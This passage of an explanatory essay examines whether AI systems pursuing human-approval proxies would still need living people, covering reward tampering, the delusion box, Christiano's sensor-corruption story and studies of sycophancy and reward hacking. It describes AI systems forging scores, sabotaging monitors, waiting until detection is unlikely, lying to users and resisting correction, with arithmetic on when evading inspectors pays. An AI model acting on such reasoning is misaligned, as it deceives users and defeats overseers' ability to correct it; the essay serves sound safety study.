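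Yudkowsky later replaced the mannequins with microscopic smiley faces filling the galaxy, and this became the best-known version of the objection. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called it contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* makes a similar criticism of the "strange definition of 'intelligence'" behind such stories.

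Yudkowsky (2006) replied in an email that a machine built on the detector would be the code, not something handed the code to inspect and return if it was wrong. His later essay, *Magical Categories*, separates telling two things apart from sorting them as somebody wishes. A superintelligence could easily see that a smiley face and a smiling woman are different, but nothing in a picture determines whether both would fall into the category that earns reward.

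He supports this by counting the possible categories. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A category divides those images into smiles and everything else, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. Any realistic set of training examples fits an enormous number of these categories, which disagree about other images. The learning method's built-in biases determine which one the machine learns. The training examples would not have included a microscopic smiley face, so nobody would have corrected the machine for classifying one as a smile.

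Hibbard answered that people constantly depend on agreeing about how to classify things, and that they agree well enough to know what others mean. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn the human consensus, and people are almost unanimous that a tiny smiley face is not a human.

Progress in machine learning has supported Hibbard on this point. Current AI models can distinguish a drawing of a smile from a happy person and explain the difference, although nobody gave them a definition. But image classifiers can still misread pictures deliberately altered to fool them. That weakness matters more when the classifier's output is a reward, because an optimiser searches for whatever produces the highest output and may find inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A machine may also understand very well what people mean by "happy" and still have the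 detector's output as its goal.

By 2004 Hibbard had replaced the fixed detector with one that kept learning. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded for agreement "from the currently recognized set of humans". Another set would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for human happiness. What the machine recognised as a person could then change as people changed. Yudkowsky thought this would only lead to the mass production of things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

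This worry is reasonable because the new design is circular. The beings that the machine already classifies as human help decide what it will classify as human next. If it wrongly accepted a hundred talking dolls, their agreement would count too, and if it could manufacture dolls, they would soon outnumber people. Requiring human agreement keeps humans in charge of the definition only if something outside the machine determines who is human.

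Even a perfect smile detector would not make people safe. Yudkowsky imagines one that accepts exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. A weak machine could get such smiles only by pleasing people. A superintelligence with advanced manufacturing could remove someone's face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky writes that the early period would be misleading, because the machine would make living people smile and the method would seem to work.

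If mannequins, smiley faces or copied faces counted as people, the machine would not need living people. If nothing else protected people and the machine used their bodies and land to make more copies, humans would go extinct.

### People whom the system alters

Even if a stricter proxy accepted answers only from living humans, a system could still satisfy it by changing them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for meeting a goal's stated criteria in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In his examples, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence might well know that nobody meant this, but its goal would still be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

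Brain stimulation of this general kind exists. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive an electric current in certain parts of the brain. Later research suggests that such a current can make an animal want more of it without giving it much pleasure. A system that needed people to report satisfaction might therefore need a more precise method, but the idea does not depend on a particular brain region.

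In 2006, Robin Lee Powell objected to Hibbard that a machine that met all six conditions could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the machine should promote long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. Powell answered that permanently stimulated pleasure centres were long-term life satisfaction, and that if they were not, the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard responded that most people would not call someone in that state satisfied with life, because they look for an active body and social life, love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation. A machine that recognised satisfaction as people do, he argued, would look for these too. Powell also objected that he cared about what people said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine would care only about what made them happy. Hibbard thought the machine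 would listen, because what people say is a very important part of how they express their emotions.

Hibbard's reply is stronger for the machine he had in mind than for most human-grounded proxies. His machine would look at a person's whole way of living, while a survey like Gallup's records only a number from 0 to 10. A woman with friends and a job she loves may answer 9, and so may a sedated woman in a locked room. An AI optimising that number would choose whichever situation was easier to produce for everyone.

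The line between improving people and altering them is also hard to draw. In a comment on Clarke's essay, Hobson writes that a law-enforcement AI could move gradually from education programmes to reducing lead pollution, and then to rewiring people's brains until they were "perfectly law abiding puppets". Reducing lead pollution also changes brains, and almost everyone would welcome it. A rule against all changes to the brain would forbid this and much of psychiatry, while a rule against harmful changes would need a definition of harm that the proxy does not contain.

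Humans who were permanently drugged or rewired would still be alive. A world of such people would therefore be curtailment, and the argument from need would hold in it, though some people would think living that way worse than death.

### Bred and engineered replacements

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an imaginary chatbot named Mink, trained to delight its users so that they keep talking to it. In the simplest version, Mink ends up wanting to do exactly what it was trained to do, and once it is powerful enough, it keeps humans who are drugged or specially bred to express delight at its conversation. This would be curtailment, because humans would still exist and Mink would need them.

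Yudkowsky and Soares then add a small complication. Mink prefers artificial conversation partners because they provide the delighted responses it wants better than humans do, so it has no use for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real AI's preferences to be more complicated than this, but they use the story to show how slight a change in what training instils could remove the need for people. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that Mink would lie about wanting such partners, so its developers could not find out just by asking.

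AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, goes further in one of its two endings, the race ending. American and Chinese AI systems secretly make a deal and design a successor, Consensus-1, that inherits the distorted goals of both. For a while people live in luxury. By 2030 the robot economy has filled most of the space available to it, and Consensus-1 comes to see the remaining humans as an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

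Years later, the Earth holds bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like offices all day, looking at reports of what is happening and excitedly approving of it. In the scenario, this satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, an earlier AI whose goals shaped the later systems. So a wish for approval from something like a human lasted through several generations of AI without saving anyone. The AI killed billions of people who could have given approval, and later made creatures better suited to giving it.

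The race ending of *AI 2027* is fiction, so it is not evidence that events will go this way, but it does show that an AI can want human-like approval and cause human extinction without contradicting itself. Making the creatures from human genes would not make them our descendants in the sense that matters here, because the allowance for descendants covers gradual change from one generation to the next. In *AI 2027* every human dies, and an AI later manufactures something that meets its needs. Gradual breeding, as in the simplest version of the Mink story, is a harder case. If Mink selected people for cheerfulness over a thousand generations, no generation would die without descendants, yet the last might resemble the creatures in those offices more than it resembled us.

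### Digital minds

Bostrom suggests that an AI with the goal of making people happy might copy human minds into computers, give them the digital equivalent of a drug, and replay a minute of the ecstasy over and over on fast hardware. This would produce far more happiness than electrodes in living brains, if the copies counted as the people the AI was meant to make happy.

Training examples could not settle whether copied minds count as people. Yudkowsky illustrates the general problem with Terri Schiavo, an American woman who spent years on life support with severe brain damage while her family fought in court over whether to let her die. A machine could not learn from examples of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. Developers today likewise have no examples of copied minds. A system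 might even accept as a person what Yudkowsky describes as a tiny agent with a happiness counter set to an enormous number, which may feel nothing.

If the AI destroys the original brains and the copies are not conscious, humanity is extinct. If the copies are conscious and continue the lives of the people they came from, humanity has survived in another form, and running those minds on a one-minute loop would severely curtail their lives. Philosophers disagree about whether such copies would be conscious and whether they would continue the original people's lives. The stored brain scans in *AI 2027* are a simpler case because nobody is running them. The people scanned might be revived later, but until that happens there are no human lives.

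Developers could try to exclude substitutes by writing a stricter test for a person. A test that required living human DNA would count laboratory cell cultures as people, such as the cells scientists have grown since 1951 from Henrietta Lacks's tumour. A test that required human behaviour would count good imitations. A list of named people would be much harder to satisfy with a substitute, but it would give the system no reason to protect anyone missing from it, including the children of listed people.

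## When a false reading is easier to get than a real one

A system that gets its answers from bred humans or copied minds needs them to pass for people when the measurement begins. If it can reach the later parts of the measurement channel, it can write the answers itself and doesn't need anyone to give them.

### Where people drop out of the measurement

In the earlier example, a system runs a country's hospitals and optimises patients' reported satisfaction. Patients receive care, form an opinion of it and enter a score on a tablet. The tablet sends the score to a database, and a program averages the scores and passes the result to the system as its reward. The system could interfere at any of these steps.

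| Where the system interferes | Example | Does it still need living patients? |
|---|---|---|
| World | It staffs the wards properly only in survey week | Yes |
| Person | It sedates patients before they answer | Yes |
| Instrument | It enters scores on the tablets itself | No |
| Record | It edits the scores in the database | No |
| Reward | It rewrites the program so that the average is always 10 | No |

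Once the system controls one part of the chain, nothing earlier in the chain affects the reading. If it enters the scores itself, they no longer depend on whether the hospitals have patients or even exist.

Forgery is also likely to take few resources. Caring for millions of patients takes staff, drugs and buildings every year, while a system with access to a column of numbers can change it with almost no effort. The third premise of the argument from need is that nothing else gives as good a reading with fewer resources. That premise fails for any system that can get this access and keep it.

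A system that cared about the patients' actual opinions would have no use for forged scores. But developers cannot rely on training to produce that system, because the opinions, the tablet entries, the database and the reward all rise and fall together as long as nobody tampers with them.

### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. The diagrams show the agent's actions, facts about the world and rewards, with arrows running from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental goal of causing an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. It can therefore have such a goal only for things that lie on a path of arrows from one of its actions to one of its rewards.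 Even then it may not have the goal, because an arrow marks only a possible influence.

In a diagram of the hospital system, the path the developers want it to use runs from its actions through better care and happier patients to the reward. Other paths reach the reward without going through the patients. Everitt and colleagues divide these into paths through the reward function and paths through its inputs.

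The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward. Its settings can change, for example when developers update it or when it learns from new human ratings. The reward that the agent receives at time t is

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world and θₜ is the function's settings at that time. The developers want the settings to be θ*, which would reward exactly the task they have in mind. They expect θₜ to match θ*, at least eventually, provided that certain conditions hold, such as nobody rewriting the program or corrupting the ratings that train it. An agent tampers with the reward function when it changes θₜ by breaking one of these conditions.

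The reward function usually receives only an observation of the world, such as a camera image or a table of survey scores, and the developers assume a certain relationship between that observation and the facts that matter. An agent tampers with the inputs when it changes this relationship beyond the range the developers intended. A robot can harmlessly change what its camera shows by turning its head, but taping a picture over the lens is tampering. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In the hospital, rewriting the averaging program would be tampering with the reward function, while forging scores would be tampering with its inputs.

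Their main example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds. One setting determines whether each rock in the goal area counts as +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. Both settings start out wrong, so the agent earns points for rocks and loses them for diamonds. The user corrects the settings if the agent walks past, but the agent can also flip either setting by standing on a particular tile. With one diamond, two rocks and the correct settings, the agent can score at most 1, by delivering only the diamond. If it sets both to +1, it can deliver everything and score 3, so an ordinary reward-maximising agent does that.

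### Designs that remove the motive

Isolating or encrypting the reward process can prevent tampering, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to keep working, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They instead look for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering.

In the simplest design, the agent judges every future by the reward function it has now. At time k, it adds up R(Sₜ; θₖ) over future times t, whereas an ordinary agent adds up R(Sₜ; θₜ). Rewriting the hospital's averaging program would then achieve nothing, because today's program would score the plan, regardless of what a later program might return.

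This can also make an agent resist legitimate corrections. If it foresees that new settings would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to keep the old ones. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that developers can remove this motive by having the agent plan as if it would always keep its present settings, even though it won't. That agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. The result assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that could show its reward function to others might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

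Judging the future by today's reward function does not protect against forged inputs, since today's averaging program would average forged scores too. To address this, Everitt and colleagues take up Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. A hospital system that had forged its surveys would presumably know it, and its beliefs would still include the neglected or missing patients. But the developers would need a reward function that could interpret those beliefs accurately. Otherwise, the agent could earn reward by getting into a state of belief that the function misinterpreted. The agent's observations would also have to reveal the facts that matter, because it cannot form accurate beliefs without them.

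A reward function could also depend on everything the agent has ever seen and done. In principle, some such function rewards only the behaviour the developers want. Everitt and colleagues concede that this may be impractical, because developers who could specify the behaviour that precisely could usually just program it.

Another approach treats people's reports as evidence of what they want, and assumes the agent cannot change what they want. The agent then gains nothing by forging reports, just as a detective who wants the truth gains nothing by planting fingerprints. It does have a reason to collect better evidence, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcibly interrogate people to get it. The developers also have to tell the agent how reports relate to wants, and they cannot check this against data, because nobody observes wants directly. A variant has the agent estimate what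 reward function people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless routine. That removes the benefit of manipulating people, but the agent may then ignore a real correction that people would not have made if it had followed the routine.

If these designs worked, they would support the argument from need, because a system that gained nothing by forging satisfaction scores would have to get them from patients. But Everitt and colleagues say the designs do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward, so a system might leave the surveys alone and sedate the patients. The designs also prevent tampering only by agents that pursue the objective they were given. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues listed turning the designs into practical algorithms as future work.

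### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would deceive themselves if it were easy. Their agents are versions of AIXI, the mathematical ideal that Turner set aside as irrelevant to real systems. Everything an agent observes passes through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to show it anything.

An agent that maximises reward programs the box to show the highest possible reward forever. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes programs the box to show the observations that count as success, as soon as that is quicker than reaching the goal. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly programs the box to show something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, because it would learn little about the outside world from observations it had chosen itself.

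The reward-maximiser may not be sure that a box exists, and Ring and Orseau calculate how confident it has to be. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and let r be the average reward it would get without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box is there. Not trying is worth at most

P × r + (1 − P)

which generously assumes that honest work earns the full reward whenever there is no box. Trying is certainly better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns 0.85, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 87% sure that it has one, and possibly much sooner.

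To deceive themselves, the goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their view of the world with a false one, so they no longer see what is going on around them. The reward-maximiser only has to falsify the reward and can keep watching everything else. The hospital system would be in the same position as the reward-maximiser, because its reward depends on a table of scores and it could follow events on the wards through other sensors. Everitt and colleagues also note that the incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent and the reward function use different observations.

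Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the best strategy for a reward-maximiser with a delusion box is the same as for an agent that only aims to survive. The reward-maximiser already gets perfect reward, so all it can do is keep that reward coming. A hospital system in this state would care about people only insofar as they helped or threatened its survival. This leaves open whether it would kill them.

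These results cover ideal agents that nobody could build, and Ring and Orseau describe much of their reasoning as "arguments" rather than proofs. The results also apply only to systems that pursue the reading itself, which Turner's rubbish-collecting robot does not. For systems that do, an easy and safe way to falsify the reading would very likely be attractive.

### When tampering pays

Nobody punishes an agent for using a delusion box, but hospital inspectors might punish a system for forging surveys. Suppose honest work scores 8.5 out of 10, while forgery scores 10 if it goes undetected and 0 if inspectors catch it. If the chance of going undetected is p, forgery scores 10p on average, which is higher than the score for honest work when p is above 85%.

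The developers could take away 20 points from a system that inspectors catch. Forgery then pays only if

10p − 20(1 − p) > 8.5

which means that p has to be above 95%. More generally, with a penalty of L points, forgery pays when the chance of getting caught is less than

1.5 / (10 + L)

where 1.5 is what the system gains by going from 8.5 to 10. A penalty of 100 reduces the acceptable risk to about 1.4%, and a penalty of 1,000 reduces it to about 0.15%. No penalty reduces it to zero, so a system that was certain of success would always choose forgery.

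A large penalty can give even an honest system a strong reason to disable its inspectors. If they wrongly accused it 1% of the time, it would lose 10 points on average to a penalty of 1,000, which is more than the 8.5 it earned. Making honest work more rewarding is safer. If honest work earned 9.5 and the penalty was 20, the risk of being caught that a system would accept would fall from 5% to about 1.7%, because forgery would add less to its score.

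A system that looks far ahead can also delay forgery until it is more likely to succeed. Suppose it plans for a hundred years, forgery today has an 80% chance of success, and inspectors who catch it reduce its reward to nothing from then on. Honest work earns 850 points over the century and immediate forgery earns 800 on average, so the system stays honest this year. But if it expects its chance of success to reach 99% in ten years, it can earn 85 points honestly and then an average of 891 by forgery, for a total of 976. The inspectors would learn nothing about its plans from its good behaviour during those ten years.

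All these penalties work only if the developers can still deliver them. Everitt and colleagues point out that the original reward function cannot penalise an agent that has already replaced it. Inspectors who discovered the forgery a month after the system took over the reward program might have no way to penalise it.

### Christiano's story of the sensors

Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (2021) gives the fullest account of how such a contest might end. The story is not his central forecast. He assumed that alignment would be somewhat harder than he expected and that society would handle AI more competently than he expected, and he placed the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each. Its AI systems keep trying to make things look good to human judges, as they were trained to do.

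In the story, machines take over factories, warehouses and construction, and then the design of new machines. People can no longer follow the reasons for a design, so they judge systems by results. They check whether the money in their accounts is growing and whether their cities survive in war games.

Some systems cheat by making results look better than they are. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks profitable until the client tries to withdraw it. A factory conspires with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make everything there appear fine.

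People correct each of these faults. They penalise a system heavily when a fraud comes to light later, so the systems learn that looking good today isn't enough. They also replace false accounts with corrected ones and use satellites to check on the city. They audit the auditors and watch their offices, and if someone interferes with one camera, a hundred others can see it.

For a long time this works. People become healthier and happier in every way they can measure. But machines now build most of the sensors and the network that carries their data. Other machines maintain the checks on them, and the real goal of these machines is that nobody ever reports a problem. People train watchdog systems to warn them of danger, but the watchdogs can always produce a frightening story, and people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. When people take a factory apart, they find components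 whose purpose they cannot work out.

Eventually the machines insert weaknesses into the sensors, destroy some of them and cut communications. They seize the data centres, replace the training data with images of perfect news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. By the machines' measure everything is now perfect, but people are "either dead or totally disempowered".

This case is hard for the argument from need because it meets many of the argument's assumptions. The systems pursue a human-grounded proxy, have long horizons, and serve people well for years. But their final goal is a record of favourable judgements, which a data centre can hold without anyone to read it. Christiano adds that a system whose goal depended only on the data reaching a copy of itself could seize the hardware running that copy instead of all the sensors. He would expect this failure to come somewhat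 earlier.

One reader objected that the story only works if the AI is too stupid to tell a measurement from the thing measured. Christiano replied that his systems understand the difference clearly but pursue the measurement anyway, like the machine in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example.

Another reader asked why some inspector AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano agreed that people would train systems to explain such dangers if the explanations made sense to them. The story therefore needs a plan whose danger people cannot see even when an AI points it out, perhaps because it depends on interactions between computer systems that nobody can analyse or feasibly simulate. He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than he usually expects. It is probably the story's weakest assumption, since inspectors need only show people enough to justify shutting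 something down, which may be much easier than explaining the whole plan. The machines do have the advantage of not needing to conspire, because even if they are competitors, as Christiano imagines, a false picture of the world could benefit many of them at once.

### Whether early attempts would give a system away

Two years earlier, in the comments beneath *What failure looks like* (2019), Shulman had answered Christiano's argument about acceptable videos by citing the "unaligned benchmark" Christiano described in 2018. The benchmark is a powerful but possibly unsafe design that any safe AI would have to compete with. One part predicts what the system would observe after each sequence of actions, another predicts how people would score those observations, and a search picks the sequence with the best predicted score.

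Christiano wrote that such a system ultimately aims to make its sensors show good things happening. It can do this by improving the world or by controlling what the sensors receive. Controlling the sensors is much easier because a picture has to satisfy far fewer constraints than the world. People could watch for suspicious actions, but the system might secretly help an outside hacker corrupt a sensor, or set up a copy of itself on another server to organise the attack. Because the system searches for whatever scores best, it would in effect be searching for attacks people cannot detect.

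A system that controls the camera can show ordinary streets no matter what has happened in them, which damages the argument from disapproval as well as the argument from need. Shulman asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no AI company would build something with this weakness.

Christiano replied that his view didn't require that confidence. The benchmark described the problem rather than the most likely outcome, and his prediction depended on people having some AI that behaved well, even if other AI behaved badly. He also thought preventing sensor corruption was "radically easier" than solving alignment as a whole. Most plausible ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate stages that hint at what is going on. A weaker AI could recognise the hints, and the plan would get a low reward. He expected this defence to break down eventually, but "quite late".

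Some arithmetic supports him about the early stages. Suppose a plan to take over the hospital surveys needs ten steps, and a monitor has a 20% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The plan has about an 11% chance of succeeding, so a system that would lose 20 points if caught should not try it. If the monitor's chance falls to 1% per step, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time, which would justify forgery without the penalty but not with it. At 0.5% per step, it succeeds slightly more than 95% of the time, and forgery is worthwhile even with the penalty. So the defence can look solid for years and then fail after a modest drop in the monitor's chance of noticing each step.

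Whether the monitor keeps up depends on the gap in capability between it and the system it watches. Developers can improve monitors too, and a monitor's job is easier in one respect, since it needs to detect only one suspicious step. But if the monitor shares a blind spot with the system, perhaps because developers trained both in similar ways, a monitor that misses one step may miss them all.

Low rewards may also teach the system the wrong lesson. When a monitor catches a plan, training makes similar plans less likely and has no effect on plans the monitor missed. Developers hope the system will learn not to corrupt sensors at all, but it could instead learn to avoid only the kinds of corruption that monitors recognise. Developers would see fewer incidents either way. The 2021 story follows the second pattern, as each repair removes the crude deceptions and leaves the subtle ones.

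A system also doesn't have to make clumsy early attempts if it can predict that they would fail. In a 2022 discussion, Christiano said that developers could probably produce laboratory cases in which an AI behaves well while its overseer can correct it, then incapacitates the overseer once it is smart enough, without any failed attempts in between. He thought such demonstrations would be valuable because they could persuade AI companies to slow down. They would also show that the absence of failed attempts is weak evidence of safety. The hints he relied on in 2019 came from the stages of a single plan, so they might still appear, but a monitor would have to catch them the first time.

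Shulman thought that, even if the monitors worked, there was unlikely to be a long middle period in which machines ran everything but still reported honestly on people. If people had fairly trustworthy AI systems, he thought they would immediately use them to build better ones and undo much of the damage. If people had already lost the power to undo it, they would lose almost all control. On that view, this kind of curtailment would tend to end in recovery or in something worse.

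## What AI systems have done to the measures they are scored on

In the hospital example, a system that sedates patients before a survey still needs patients, while one that edits the database does not. Researchers have seen milder versions of both in real AI systems. Chatbots have learned to flatter or mislead the people who rate them. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs over many steps, have tried to get hold of the answers to their tests or to fool the program that marks them. The argument from need applies only to the chatbots' behaviour, which still requires a person to give the rating.

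### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Developers once relied mainly on paid raters to judge a chatbot's answers. Ratings from ordinary users cost nothing and are a better measure of whether customers are happy, so companies have a commercial reason to train on them too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training might do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small chatbot that already behaved safely and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models.

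In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist and described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. They gave good ratings to replies that supported the urge, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot was encouraging them.

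Most real users would probably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users willing to reward it. The chatbot learned to identify these users from hints about their character. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else sensible advice. After the training, it scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when they need correction.

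Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filtering model missed. The machines in Christiano's 2021 story respond to repairs in the same way.

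Williams and colleagues used no real users and chose settings where they expected trouble, so we cannot use their results to estimate how often a commercial chatbot would behave like this. The results do show that an AI's need for human ratings may do little to protect the people who give them. Someone who takes drugs on a chatbot's advice may not be alive to rate it next year, but this training counted ratings over only one or two messages, so the chatbot gained nothing by looking after its raters.

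There is no sign that the chatbot weighed its users' lives against their ratings. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a milder form of the problem reached users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. An updated version of GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

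OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, the company thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several changes were made at once, we cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes in this case.

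OpenAI's checks also missed the failure. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. User approval had therefore helped both to train the model and to justify releasing it, so a model that won approval by flattery could pass.

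OpenAI could still correct this mistake within days, which fits the early part of Christiano's story, when people notice that a proxy has gone wrong and repair it. The episode also shows why people might notice late. The warning came from a few testers' impressions, and OpenAI trusted those less than its figures.

### How strongly people reward agreement

Experiments with people show that flattery can earn better ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the person asking every time, but the models on average told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

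In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic version came away more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and trusted it more. The experiment measured what people said they would do, so the effect on their relationships is unknown, but a system optimising those ratings would be rewarded for making people's judgement worse.

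However, developers may not be training on such a strong preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers. It calculated the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, and did the same separately for cases where the user had made a mistaken moral or personal claim.

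| Collection | All comparisons | User's moral or personal claim was mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers using a public site) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three collections, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, and so where agreeing was accurate. These results are good evidence against the idea that raters generally want flattery. But the Chatbot Arena figure for mistaken claims is still large, and the differences between collections suggest that a developer's choice of raters and instructions can matter a great deal. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used an AI model to grade the answers. Two other graders gave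 overall results in the same direction.

Even if raters only weakly prefer agreement, something in the later stages of training makes models give in to users who object. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from the first training on text to public release. Every version with further training dropped answers because a user objected, which models trained only on text rarely did. The further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from people's preferences, so human ratings may be only part of the cause.

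### Sycophancy in ordinary use

Serious cases seem to be rare. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgements or take actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though rates were much higher when people discussed personal matters such as relationships.

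In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. They also note that some people may want to defer to an AI.

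A chatbot may flatter users more when it has more information about them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Williams's chatbot had also learned to treat people differently based on hints about their character. Information about users helps a chatbot serve them, but it may also help it identify which of them will reward bad advice.

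Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found that telling a model not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy moderately and sometimes made it worse. Getting the model to consider what it would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy to near zero in all six models tested, and the models still responded to real evidence. This remedy changes how a model answers a question, but not what its training rewarded.

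### What models learn when cheating pays

The other behaviour, interfering with the scoring, is easiest to see in programming, where developers usually score a model by running tests on its code. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a broken program pass its tests.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, an experiment on how reward hacking might change a model's wider behaviour. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its trainers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help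 with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks it did on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked much better. It went on cheating but largely stopped misbehaving elsewhere, perhaps because it no longer learned to see itself as a system that breaks rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues had told the model how to cheat and chosen tasks that allowed it, so the experiment shows that this behaviour can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

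*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to get the same protection differently, by first training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then trained the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour, so reading that cheating was harmless apparently did not change what the model learned from being rewarded for it.

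### Cheating when a task is hard

Cheating has become common enough to spoil some measurements. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. On some tasks, the model had obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

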